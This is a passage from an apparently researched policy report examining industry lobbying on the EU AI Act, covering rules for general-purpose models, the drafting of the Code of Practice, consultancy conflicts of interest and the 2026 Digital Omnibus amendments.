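| Industry organisations other than providers and deployers | 20.9% |
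| Providers of AI systems | 15.1% |
| Civil society organisations | 14.1% |
| Deployers, which use AI systems | 11.2% |
| Academia | 10.7% |
| Public authorities | 8.1% |
| Citizens | 5.7% |
| Others | 13.3% |

CEPS puts the combined share of industry organisations, providers and deployers at 47.2%, and warns that the consultation may not represent the people AI affects most. Some imbalance is expected, because companies need to know whether the law covers their products and few private citizens will answer 88 questions. In the Digital Fairness Act consultation, by contrast, consumers sent 74% of the responses, even excluding those from the campaign.

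Funders were much harder to identify than respondents. The questionnaire asked for an organisation's name, size, country and sector, and whether it was answering on behalf of others, but not who funded its work. About 85% of respondents agreed to have at least their organisation's name published, so a reader who recognised a think tank could look up its donors elsewhere. No one seems to have published a count of how many submissions on the AI Act named a funder.

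Missing information about funders also affects research on consultations. Tallberg and colleagues divide respondents into businesses and everyone else, and assume that research institutes and non-profits have motives other than profit. If some of those groups took company money and shared the companies' views, the gap between industry-funded and independent respondents would be larger than the one the researchers measured.

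The organisation that summarises consultation replies can have its own ties to funders. Microsoft answered the AI Office's consultation and was also a corporate member in 2025 of CEPS, which summarised the replies. The CEPS report shows no obvious favouritism, and a summary written to please industry would hardly have stressed that industry was over-represented. But CEPS decided which concerns to describe as major and recommended what the AI Office should do next, including clearer ways for small companies to comply.

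The Commission used these consultations and other feedback to draft its guidelines on the definition and the bans, according to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC (2025). Unlike American agencies, the Commission does not have to answer each significant comment, so outsiders cannot count accepted and rejected arguments as Love did. The EU institutions also heard from companies outside the written replies. Companies met lawmakers privately while the Act was under negotiation, and model providers had their own workshops during the drafting of the Code of Practice.

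## Lobbying on general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models changed at almost every stage of the negotiations. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, compares the successive drafts, which placed very different duties on the companies that make these models. The lobbying is unusually well documented because journalists and campaigners obtained many company papers through freedom-of-information requests.

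| Text | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None specific to general-purpose AI |
| Council draft, November 2021 | None, unless the system had a purpose the Act covered or became part of a system it covered |
| Council draft, June 2022 | Some of the duties for high-risk AI, unless the maker ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions |
| Council position, December 2022 | Similar duties in principle, with the Commission to settle the details later |
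| Parliament position, June 2023 | Reduce foreseeable risks, check training data and write extensive documentation; for models that generate content, also disclose that AI made it and summarise copyrighted training data |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Follow a code of conduct and describe each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first |
| Final deal, December 2023 | For all models, technical documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content; for models with systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

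Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", powerful models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The final Act went back to the term "general-purpose AI model".

### From no rules to postponed rules

The Commission's proposal imposed duties based on how AI was used. A company that sold software for screening job applicants would have had to meet strict requirements, but a company whose language model could screen applicants, among many other things, would not. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, cites Council minutes in which the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

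France, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2022, proposed applying some of the duties for high-risk systems to the makers of general-purpose systems. Google objected in public and in private. At a Politico conference that Google sponsored in April, where Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei also appeared, a Google vice-president argued that the companies adapting a model to a particular task should be the ones to comply. At a meeting with the Commission in June, according to Wang, Google said it could accept duties to keep technical documentation and inform its customers, but it opposed placing the main burden on developers and asked for exemptions for open-source and research models. In July it argued in a paper sent to the Commission that general-purpose systems were "not themselves high-risk" and that the rules on data, human oversight and transparency would be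 "difficult or impossible to meet in practice".

Google's argument about oversight had merit, because a developer cannot supervise how a hospital uses its model. The argument was weaker for training data, because the hospital cannot check data that only the developer has seen.

In late September 2022 the Czech presidency, which had taken over from France, published a draft that kept the duties but postponed the details. The Commission would first consult and study the effects, then adapt the rules about a year and a half after the Act took effect. The Council adopted this approach in December. Schyns attributes the delay to lobbying by the technology companies and the US government.

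The best-known document from this period is an open letter to the Czech presidency arguing that general-purpose AI did not need its own part of the law. Schyns attributes the letter to Microsoft. Wang dates it to 7 November and counts 23 signatories, including Microsoft. If Wang's date is right, the letter cannot have caused the postponement, which had appeared in the draft more than a month earlier. The Council also kept the section that the signatories opposed. Google's July paper came early enough to have contributed to the postponement.

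Some of the lobbying went through other organisations. In September the Software Alliance, a trade association that Microsoft helped to create, urged the EU in a letter to reject the general-purpose rules. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, also signed the letter. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, advised its members not to sign. It argued that exempting developers of general-purpose models would leave small companies that used the models with the cost of compliance. Allied for Startups replied that it forms its positions with its member associations and that the rules would cover many European start-ups too.

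### Meetings with members of Parliament

Schyns found 1,012 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had recorded by mid-January 2023. Companies took part in 391 and trade associations in 174, so 565 meetings, or 56%, were with business interests. Civil society groups had 130 meetings, and academics, think tanks and research institutes had 127.

The count of 565 meetings includes any meeting whose recorded subject was AI, although a PYMNTS summary describes them as being "on the AI Act". The count is also incomplete, because only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs had to report their meetings, and one political group reported none. Assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report theirs.

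Google had the most meetings, with 28, but the European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft with 14. Members of the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the meetings with industry. Amendments from these two groups would have given the original developers limited duties, while the Greens and the Left wanted to classify systems with no fixed use as high-risk. Lobbyists may have changed some members' minds, but the pattern would look the same if they mostly met members who already agreed with them.

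Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that business interests took part in 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had reported for 2023 by mid-October. The busiest month was March, when there were 67 meetings and the co-rapporteurs proposed classifying systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, of which 84 (87%) were with business, 12 with civil society and one with an academic or research institute. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the business share for 2023 at 78%.

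### OpenAI's paper and Parliament's text

OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in Time magazine the following June, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It preferred to rely on the Act's separate rules for labelling AI-generated content.

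OpenAI also wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long new assessment. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, two areas the proposal treated as high-risk, so that uses such as drafting a job description, or writing exam questions that a teacher would then review, would not count as high-risk.

Parliament's June 2023 position matched several of these requests. It left out the amendment on human-looking content and did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. According to Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, the Act had also gained an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Parliament added the duties for foundation models. OpenAI told Time that it supported a separate category for these models.

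Parliament's version was a negotiating position, not the final text of the law, as Time called it. Time also did not trace OpenAI's paper from the Commission and Council to the members of Parliament who rewrote the rules. OpenAI could have reached them directly, since members reported seven meetings with the company in 2023. But Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same thing, so Parliament might have made these changes without OpenAI.

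OpenAI publicly asked for regulation. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems, and he then toured world capitals calling for global rules. That same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said it had no plans to leave. A company can consistently want licences for the most powerful systems and think that GPT-3 was not high-risk. Leufer argued that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but resisted when lawmakers tried to make such measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

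Accounts also differ on whether Parliament gave in to the companies. *Byte by byte* calls their lobbying apparently successful, because Parliament abandoned the plan to treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk. Wang considers Parliament's text evidence that it resisted, because the text was stricter than the Council's version and had no exemption for open-source models. Both descriptions are accurate, but they compare the text with different proposals.

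### The turn of autumn 2023

At the end of June 2023, executives from about 150 European companies signed an open letter against Parliament's rules. They argued that the rules would regulate foundation models heavily whatever their use, and would impose "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". They said this would create a productivity gap between Europe and the United States. Three people initiated the letter: the chairman of Airbus, a partner in a venture capital fund, and Cédric O.

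O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022. He then became an adviser to Mistral, a French start-up founded in spring 2023 to build language models, and later its main lobbyist. In office he had said "we need more regulation" of AI, even if European law then differed from American law. In 2023 he wrote that the planned rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Corporate Europe Observatory says that the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. His financial tie to Mistral is clear, but it may not be the only reason he changed his mind. Between his two statements, ChatGPT came out and France gained a language-model company of its own.

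Just over two months after its founding, when it had few employees, Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department. President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder later wrote that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November, including one with the chancellor. In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha argued that the EU should regulate applications rather than models, and the German government took up this point.

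Negotiators from Parliament and the Council were moving towards a tiered system with stricter rules for the most capable models when, on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models. Agence Europe called the three countries' new position a "U-turn". Brussels Signal (2023) reports that Parliament's officials walked out of the talks over the attempt to change the law's basic approach.

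In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), an unofficial discussion paper, the French, German and Italian governments argued that rules for models would contradict the Act's risk-based approach, because the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. They also wanted a framework that fostered innovation and competition so that European companies could succeed. Rinke, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, quotes their alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and their opposition to "un-tested norms". They proposed penalties only after repeated breaches.

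An earlier plan would have made the code binding only on the largest providers, which were mainly American. According to The Decoder, the three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. They therefore asked for a code that covered all providers, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha. This was an unusual request from governments trying to protect their start-ups, but a code with no initial penalties would have placed little burden on them.

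### What the companies got in the final deal

After about 36 hours of talks in December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding rules with two tiers. The lower tier has lighter duties for many open-source models. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations fall into the stricter tier by default. Corporate Europe Observatory says that GPT-4 was the only model above this threshold at the time.

The companies had not all wanted the same outcome. In October, Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models, which it compared to regulating how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models and, according to Wang, proposed a computing threshold to identify them. Microsoft's paper is dated 13 October, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering such a tier, and *Byte by byte* concludes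 that the company had inside knowledge. It may have, but members of Parliament had been discussing tiers since April, so Microsoft could have anticipated the idea or been promoting its own.

| Request | Who made it | Did the final Act follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| No section on general-purpose AI | Microsoft and 22 others, 2022 | No |
| No special tier for advanced models | Google, 2023 | No |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft, 2023 | Partly; other models have lighter duties |
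| No disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2023 | No; providers must publish a summary of training content |
| No required role for independent experts | Microsoft, 2023 | Mostly; the Act does not make providers of advanced models use outside testers |
| Energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Microsoft, 2023 | Mostly; providers document energy use |
| Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | No |

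The summary of training content is the clearest defeat for the companies. Google had called the proposed copyright disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement", and Microsoft had called it "disproportionate and burdensome". Negotiators also made the computing threshold stricter in the last weeks. Wang reports that a compromise draft of 20 November set it at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than in the final deal. (Wang describes the threshold as operations per second, but it measures the total used in training.)

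The stricter duties did not apply to most models, and Parliament's requirement to assess risks to fundamental rights no longer covered every foundation model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder pointed to "significant improvements on the finish line". *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act* (Meyer, 2023) reported that technology lobbyists and digital rights groups both criticised the deal. The negotiators had left much of the detail to the Code of Practice, where companies continued to apply pressure, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025).

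### Where funded research appears

Researchers with ties to industry funders were most visible before the Commission published its proposal. From 2018, a 52-member expert group advised the Commission on AI. Nearly half the members represented businesses, and Schyns counts nine academics and civil society members with financial ties to large technology companies. One was Andrea Renda, who held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe while he was in the group. He later co-wrote the CEPS study of compliance costs that the Commission used for its proposal. Another was the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, who joined a short-lived advisory council at Google. Both said they saw no conflict of interest.

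The CEPS study, like the Commission's proposal, emphasized specific uses, and Google later made a similar argument. But the Commission had good reason to regulate uses in 2021, when few products relied on general-purpose models, and the researchers who wrote the study later disputed Mueller's €31 billion claim. The expert group also finished its main work years before negotiators argued about foundation models, which limits what funded experts could have contributed to that dispute.

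Where research most clearly influenced the later drafts, it made the rules stricter. Parliament largely took its definition of a foundation model from a Stanford University paper, which listed risks such as bias, misuse, environmental costs and the growing power of large technology companies. Another Stanford study found that most providers did not meet Parliament's proposed requirements. Abdalla and Abdalla showed that Stanford's computer scientists have many ties to industry, but companies that wanted to avoid new duties had little to gain from either paper.

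Almost all the known documents from 2022 and 2023 are direct lobbying rather than lobbying through think tanks. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sent papers under their own names. Meta gave national governments a 134-page table modelled on the negotiators' working document, with the compromise column replaced by "Meta's suggestion". DIGITALEUROPE (2023) published its recommendations for the final talks.

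These documents are not enough to show that industry-funded research weakened the rules on general-purpose models. Such research may still have reached negotiators in private, and the 127 meetings that members of Parliament held with academics, think tanks and research institutes are not sorted by funder.

### Why three governments changed course

Shortly before the final deal, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* called the three governments' change of position "the result of Big Tech’s intense lobbying". American companies had been making the governments' main argument, that the EU should regulate applications and not the technology, since 2022. Google and Microsoft also sent position papers to national governments during the trilogues. But the same companies had lobbied Parliament heavily in early 2023 without preventing new duties, and by October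 Microsoft was asking for narrower rules for models rather than no rules.

By March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory said that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales". It still saw a link to the American companies, because Microsoft had announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in February. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed less lobbying from large American companies towards the end, when Mistral was making their case for them. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The partnership makes this a reasonable question, but no published document shows that the two companies coordinated their lobbying or agreed on the deal during the negotiations.

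National industrial policy explains the turn without any such arrangement. France and Germany each had a promising AI company and feared dependence on American ones. The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. A Commission briefing cited by Wang put the American share of foundation models at 73% and the Chinese share at 15%. Industrial policy also fits the timing, since France proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral existed, and opposed binding ones in 2023. That contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because France held the Council presidency when it made the 2022 proposal, and a country in that role is supposed to seek agreement and not just promote its own position.

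Wang argues that the start-ups themselves made the difference. The thesis considers three possible reasons why they succeeded where larger American companies had failed:

- They had privileged access to their own governments.
- They used different arguments or tactics.
- Officials found them more credible.

Wang rejects the second reason, because both groups warned about competitiveness and combined private meetings with public threats. The start-ups did not provide better technical information either. Wang argues that officials trusted the start-ups more because they competed with the American companies and represented Europe's hopes for technological independence.

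Wang's argument about access is plausible but relies on incomplete records. Wang found few records of American companies lobbying national governments directly. But many EU countries do not publish records of such meetings, and documents released by Sweden show that Google and Microsoft did approach national governments. Wang also understates the American companies' earlier success, because the Council had postponed its rules and Parliament had dropped the high-risk label before the start-ups became involved.

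Wang could not observe how officials judged the information they received, and acknowledges that the evidence on credibility is therefore indirect. Credibility is also hard to separate from industrial policy. A minister who wants a national AI champion will listen to Mistral whether or not he finds its claims more believable than Google's. Internal government notes could help distinguish the two explanations. If officials had checked the start-ups' claims and found them more reliable, that would support Wang's explanation. If ministers had already decided to oppose binding rules before they met the start-ups, industrial policy would be the better explanation, and the lobbying would have mattered less than the start-ups or their critics suggest.

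## Lobbying on the Code of Practice and the later revision of EU rules

Because the AI Act left so much detail to the Code of Practice, model providers began lobbying its drafters in autumn 2024. A year later, the Commission proposed amending the Act itself, which gave industry another chance to change the law.

### How the experts drafted the Code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and invited comments on each. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final Code came out on 10 July.

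Corporate Europe Observatory reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest in taking part and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, although most accounts give a figure of about 1,000 participants. Participation seems to have fallen as the work went on. A researcher's document request on AsktheEU, a website for requests to EU institutions, puts the number of feedback forms the Commission holds at roughly 354 on the first draft, 229 on the second and 158 on the third. The first drop is hard to interpret because participants could also fill in a separate working-group form on the later drafts. Between the second and third drafts, general forms fell by 31% and forms for one working group by 29%, though the figures do not show who stopped commenting.

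Civil society groups complained that they could not keep up. Many had only one or two people following the whole process. They sometimes had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the working-group chairs. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees, which also included Mistral. The other 350 or so organisations could attend plenaries and working-group meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments.

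Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, officials were saying that only minor changes were possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers in the drafting process. Google was right that developers were outnumbered, since only about 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were providers. But outnumbering the providers gave the others little advantage in meetings where most people could not speak, and the providers could also talk to the drafters separately.

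A Commission spokesperson told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. But the Commission did have grounds for treating providers differently, because Article 56 of the Act gives them a larger role than civil society and the experts needed to know which tests were practical. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank that took part, said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Commission had included civil society although the Act did not require it.

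The providers may have had a further advantage near the end. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official, so he may have had good information, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source for the claim.

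### What the lobby papers asked for

The main evidence of influence on the Code comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published in April 2025. The two campaign groups relied on confidential lobby papers and on interviews, some with people who asked not to be named. The papers are the stronger evidence, because readers can compare them with the drafts. Only the anonymous interviews support some claims about the process, such as that organisers broke a promise to circulate minutes of the provider workshops.

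The second draft required providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a loss of human oversight, but let them choose whether to examine "additional risks for consideration". Large-scale illegal discrimination was in the mandatory group. Google and Microsoft each sent national governments a paper that asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make assessing this risk optional. The third draft made it optional unless the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide what was foreseeable.

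The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, either directly or through a trade association that supplied the text. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change. The companies had a reasonable legal argument, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler models can also discriminate. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights, and a model with hundreds of millions of users can spread discrimination much further than a small one. The experts may have accepted the companies' argument on its merits, or because they feared the companies would refuse to sign.

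Because the Code was voluntary, providers had some bargaining power. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. In February 2025, months before the text was final, it announced that it would not sign. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was giving this threat too much weight. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and refusing means more work for them. The Commission could also make the Code generally valid across the EU without the companies' agreement.

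Other pressures pushed in the same direction. The American government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and the Commission was already trying to reduce the burden of EU rules on business. At a summit in Paris in February, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Code, promised that it would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier, and their complaints may have prompted her promise, but it also fitted the Commission's existing policy.

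Copyright caused the fiercest dispute. The trade association BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter, and Google and Microsoft said that the early drafts would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft replaced several firm duties with "reasonable efforts". Writers wanted providers to list each work they had used, so that authors could complain or check whether a company had respected their refusal to let their work be used. Corporate Europe Observatory has a small stake in this dispute because Meta used at least two of its books to train a model.

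### From the third draft to the final Code

The campaign groups published their investigation before the final Code came out, so their conclusions apply only to the first three drafts. The final text did not simply continue the trend they described.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Optional risk | Not among the four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess, but providers must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks |
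| Copyright in datasets from other companies | Providers check the data ("due diligence") | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards to prevent it, and a ban on infringing uses in the provider's terms |

The final Code was weaker than the third draft on datasets from other companies but firmer on infringing output. Even so, it requires only "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against such output, which leaves providers some discretion. Discrimination did not return to the list of risks that providers must always assess, which consists of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

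Most of the central safety duties remained in the Code. Providers of the most advanced models must write a safety framework, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents. They must also have outside experts evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. On outside evaluation, the Code went further than the Act and against Microsoft's 2023 request.

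The final Code may fall short of the Act on energy documentation. The Act requires providers to document the energy their models use, but the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament complained about this to the Commission, which answered that it could only approve or reject the Code as a whole. The member then complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. She asked the Commission to justify its position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*) and closed the inquiry in October 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). There is no public evidence that lobbying produced the exemption.

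Most of the large providers were among the 21 companies, including Amazon and Aleph Alpha, that signed the whole Code. Meta and Apple, both invited to the provider workshops, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories. The AI Office now chairs a taskforce where signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently, so they still have a regular channel to the regulator.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) defends the Code and the way it was drafted. It argues that the Code clarified companies' obligations and that the "transparent, inclusive" drafting gave other governments a model to learn from. It also notes that most companies signed despite their complaints. Their signatures could mean that the Code was tolerable without being weak, or that the drafters had removed whatever the companies could not accept. Meta's refusal to sign does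 not show which explanation is right, because Meta announced its decision before it could read the final text.

In discussing lobbying, the think tank notes that some civil society groups welcomed the open process but found it too fast and too technical to follow. It also recommends that the AI Office publish a report on the drafting that covers which meetings should be open and how officials can deal with very powerful companies. Such a report would be useful because much of what outsiders know about the provider workshops comes from people who were not allowed to attend.

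### The consultancy contract

The 13 experts had administrative help from outside the Commission. Under an existing framework contract from 2022, the AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and CEPS to support the drafting. All three had ties to model providers:

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt Copilot, its generative AI assistant, and gave it a "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, while Wavestone was already working on the Code. It also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses.
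- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- CEPS had several model providers among its corporate members.

These ties differ in strength. A consultancy that helps businesses adopt Copilot earns more when more of them adopt it, and strict rules on models could slow adoption. CEPS gets only a small part of its income from any one company. Earlier reports said that Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. That may be true if Microsoft counts as a partner and not a client, but it omits a commercial relationship that readers would want to know about.

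The risk also depends on what the contractors did. People who dealt with them told Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the contractors managed communications with participants, collected questions, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that went into the drafting. If this is right, the contractors did not write the Code, but they could have affected which objections the experts noticed. Nobody has published an example of a summary that favoured a provider. Wavestone refused to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not reply.

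EU law requires the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could stop it from doing the work impartially. The Commission also asked bidders to declare any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has written about such rules for Parliament, told the campaign groups that ties to technology companies are not automatically a conflict and that the Commission has wide discretion. He considered the ties legal but potentially problematic in a democracy. It is not publicly known whether the contractors declared the ties or whether the Commission checked them, which Demmke considered the important questions.

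In early June 2025 the two groups took the case to the Ombudsman, saying the Commission had not responded to their concerns, as Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, the groups argued that the Commission should have rejected the contract because Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI.

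They had some precedent. In 2020 the previous Ombudsman examined a contract under which the asset manager BlackRock studied how bank supervisors should treat environmental and social factors, and found that the Commission should have been “more vigilant” (Agence Europe, *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*). In 2023 the Commission ended a contract for a study of merger policy with a consultancy that specialised in competition law, because people might see the result as biased. The European Ombudsman (2023) closed that case without ruling on the conflict of interest. But both contracts were for policy studies, whereas the consortium for the Code supported the experts who wrote it. The Commission could argue that this made a conflict less serious.

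The complaint about the Code has no published outcome as of December 2026. In spring 2026, Anjinho listed her three current inquiries on AI in an interview covered in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and none concerned the contract. She may have closed the complaint or never opened an inquiry. The groups have shown that the ties existed, but no published decision has established that the Commission broke its rules.

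### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data protection, online tracking and AI, which it presented as simplification that would make Europe more competitive. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared eight of the changes with lobby papers from technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby (2026), another campaign group, counted seven that closely matched industry positions. The exception would let companies make more decisions about people by computer alone. The analysis attributes that change mainly to insurers, although technology companies would benefit too.

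Some of the Commission's proposals match industry requests closely, and others only loosely. Dot Europe, an association of internet companies, asked the Commission not to make companies register an AI system if they had judged for themselves that it posed no significant risk, and the Commission proposed exactly that. Google's request and the Commission's proposal would both limit people's access to their own data, but for different reasons. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests that would take a disproportionate effort to answer, while the Commission proposed to let them refuse when a person was abusing the right of access.

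The seven-out-of-eight figure also does not measure the share of industry's requests that the Commission accepted, because the campaign groups chose which changes to examine and did not count the requests it refused. Their own examples include Meta's request to pause the whole AI Act and DigitalEurope's request to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether, neither of which the Commission proposed.

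The Good Lobby overstates its case when it argues that the technology industry in effect wrote the proposals because the Commission sidelined public consultation. Several of the industry papers in the comparison are replies to a public call for views that anyone could have answered. The criticism that the Commission did not do a proper impact assessment is more serious, since officials who have not studied a rule's effects depend more on what lobbyists tell them.

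Three of the eight changes concerned the AI Act. Parliament and the Council altered two of them before they adopted the law:

| Change to the AI Act | Industry request | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of systems that a company considers not to be high-risk | Dot Europe: no duty to register them | No duty to register them | Duty to register kept |
| Start of the duties for high-risk systems | CCIA and DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after guidance or standards are ready | Delay of up to about a year and a half | Delay to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
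| Use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias | Google: allow it for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Wider permission | Wider permission, but only where "strictly necessary" |

Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the two safeguards legislators restored. So industry won the delay, lost on registration and got part of what it wanted on sensitive data. A comparison that stopped at the Commission's proposal would count all three as industry successes. The other five changes concern data protection and online tracking, which the Commission put in a separate bill.

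The delay was probably the most valuable of the three to companies, but it also had a practical justification. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish technical standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, and missed both that deadline and a later one in August. Parliament's research service reports that the first of these standards came out only in October 2026. Without a delay, companies would have had to follow rules in August 2026 with no agreed way to show compliance. Lobbying may have affected the length of the delay, but the missing standards would have given the Commission a reason to propose one anyway.

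Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that they came into force in late July, three days after publication. Besides relaxing rules, the new law bans both apps that create fake nude images of people and the use of AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It also gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

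Some critics thought the legislators had done too little for business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo writes that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the delay gave the EU time but did not fix the law. Her criticism suggests that industry won less than the campaign groups feared in January, though a company that expected to comply in August 2026 still gained 16 months.

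The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which are the rules that matter most to the model providers. The chief executives of leading European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in both the Act and the Code, and Meta and the American government had also wanted a pause.

### The Commission's AI envoy

In June 2026, as the Omnibus neared its final vote, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. He advises the Commission's president and Virkkunen on how European industry can use more AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens and used to run the software company SAP. The Commission said in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that its own staff did not have the same breadth of expertise.

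Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl, The Good Lobby and Transparency International EU wrote to the Commission that month to object. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) lists three of the posts that worried them: Snabe chaired Siemens and sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory also said that Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

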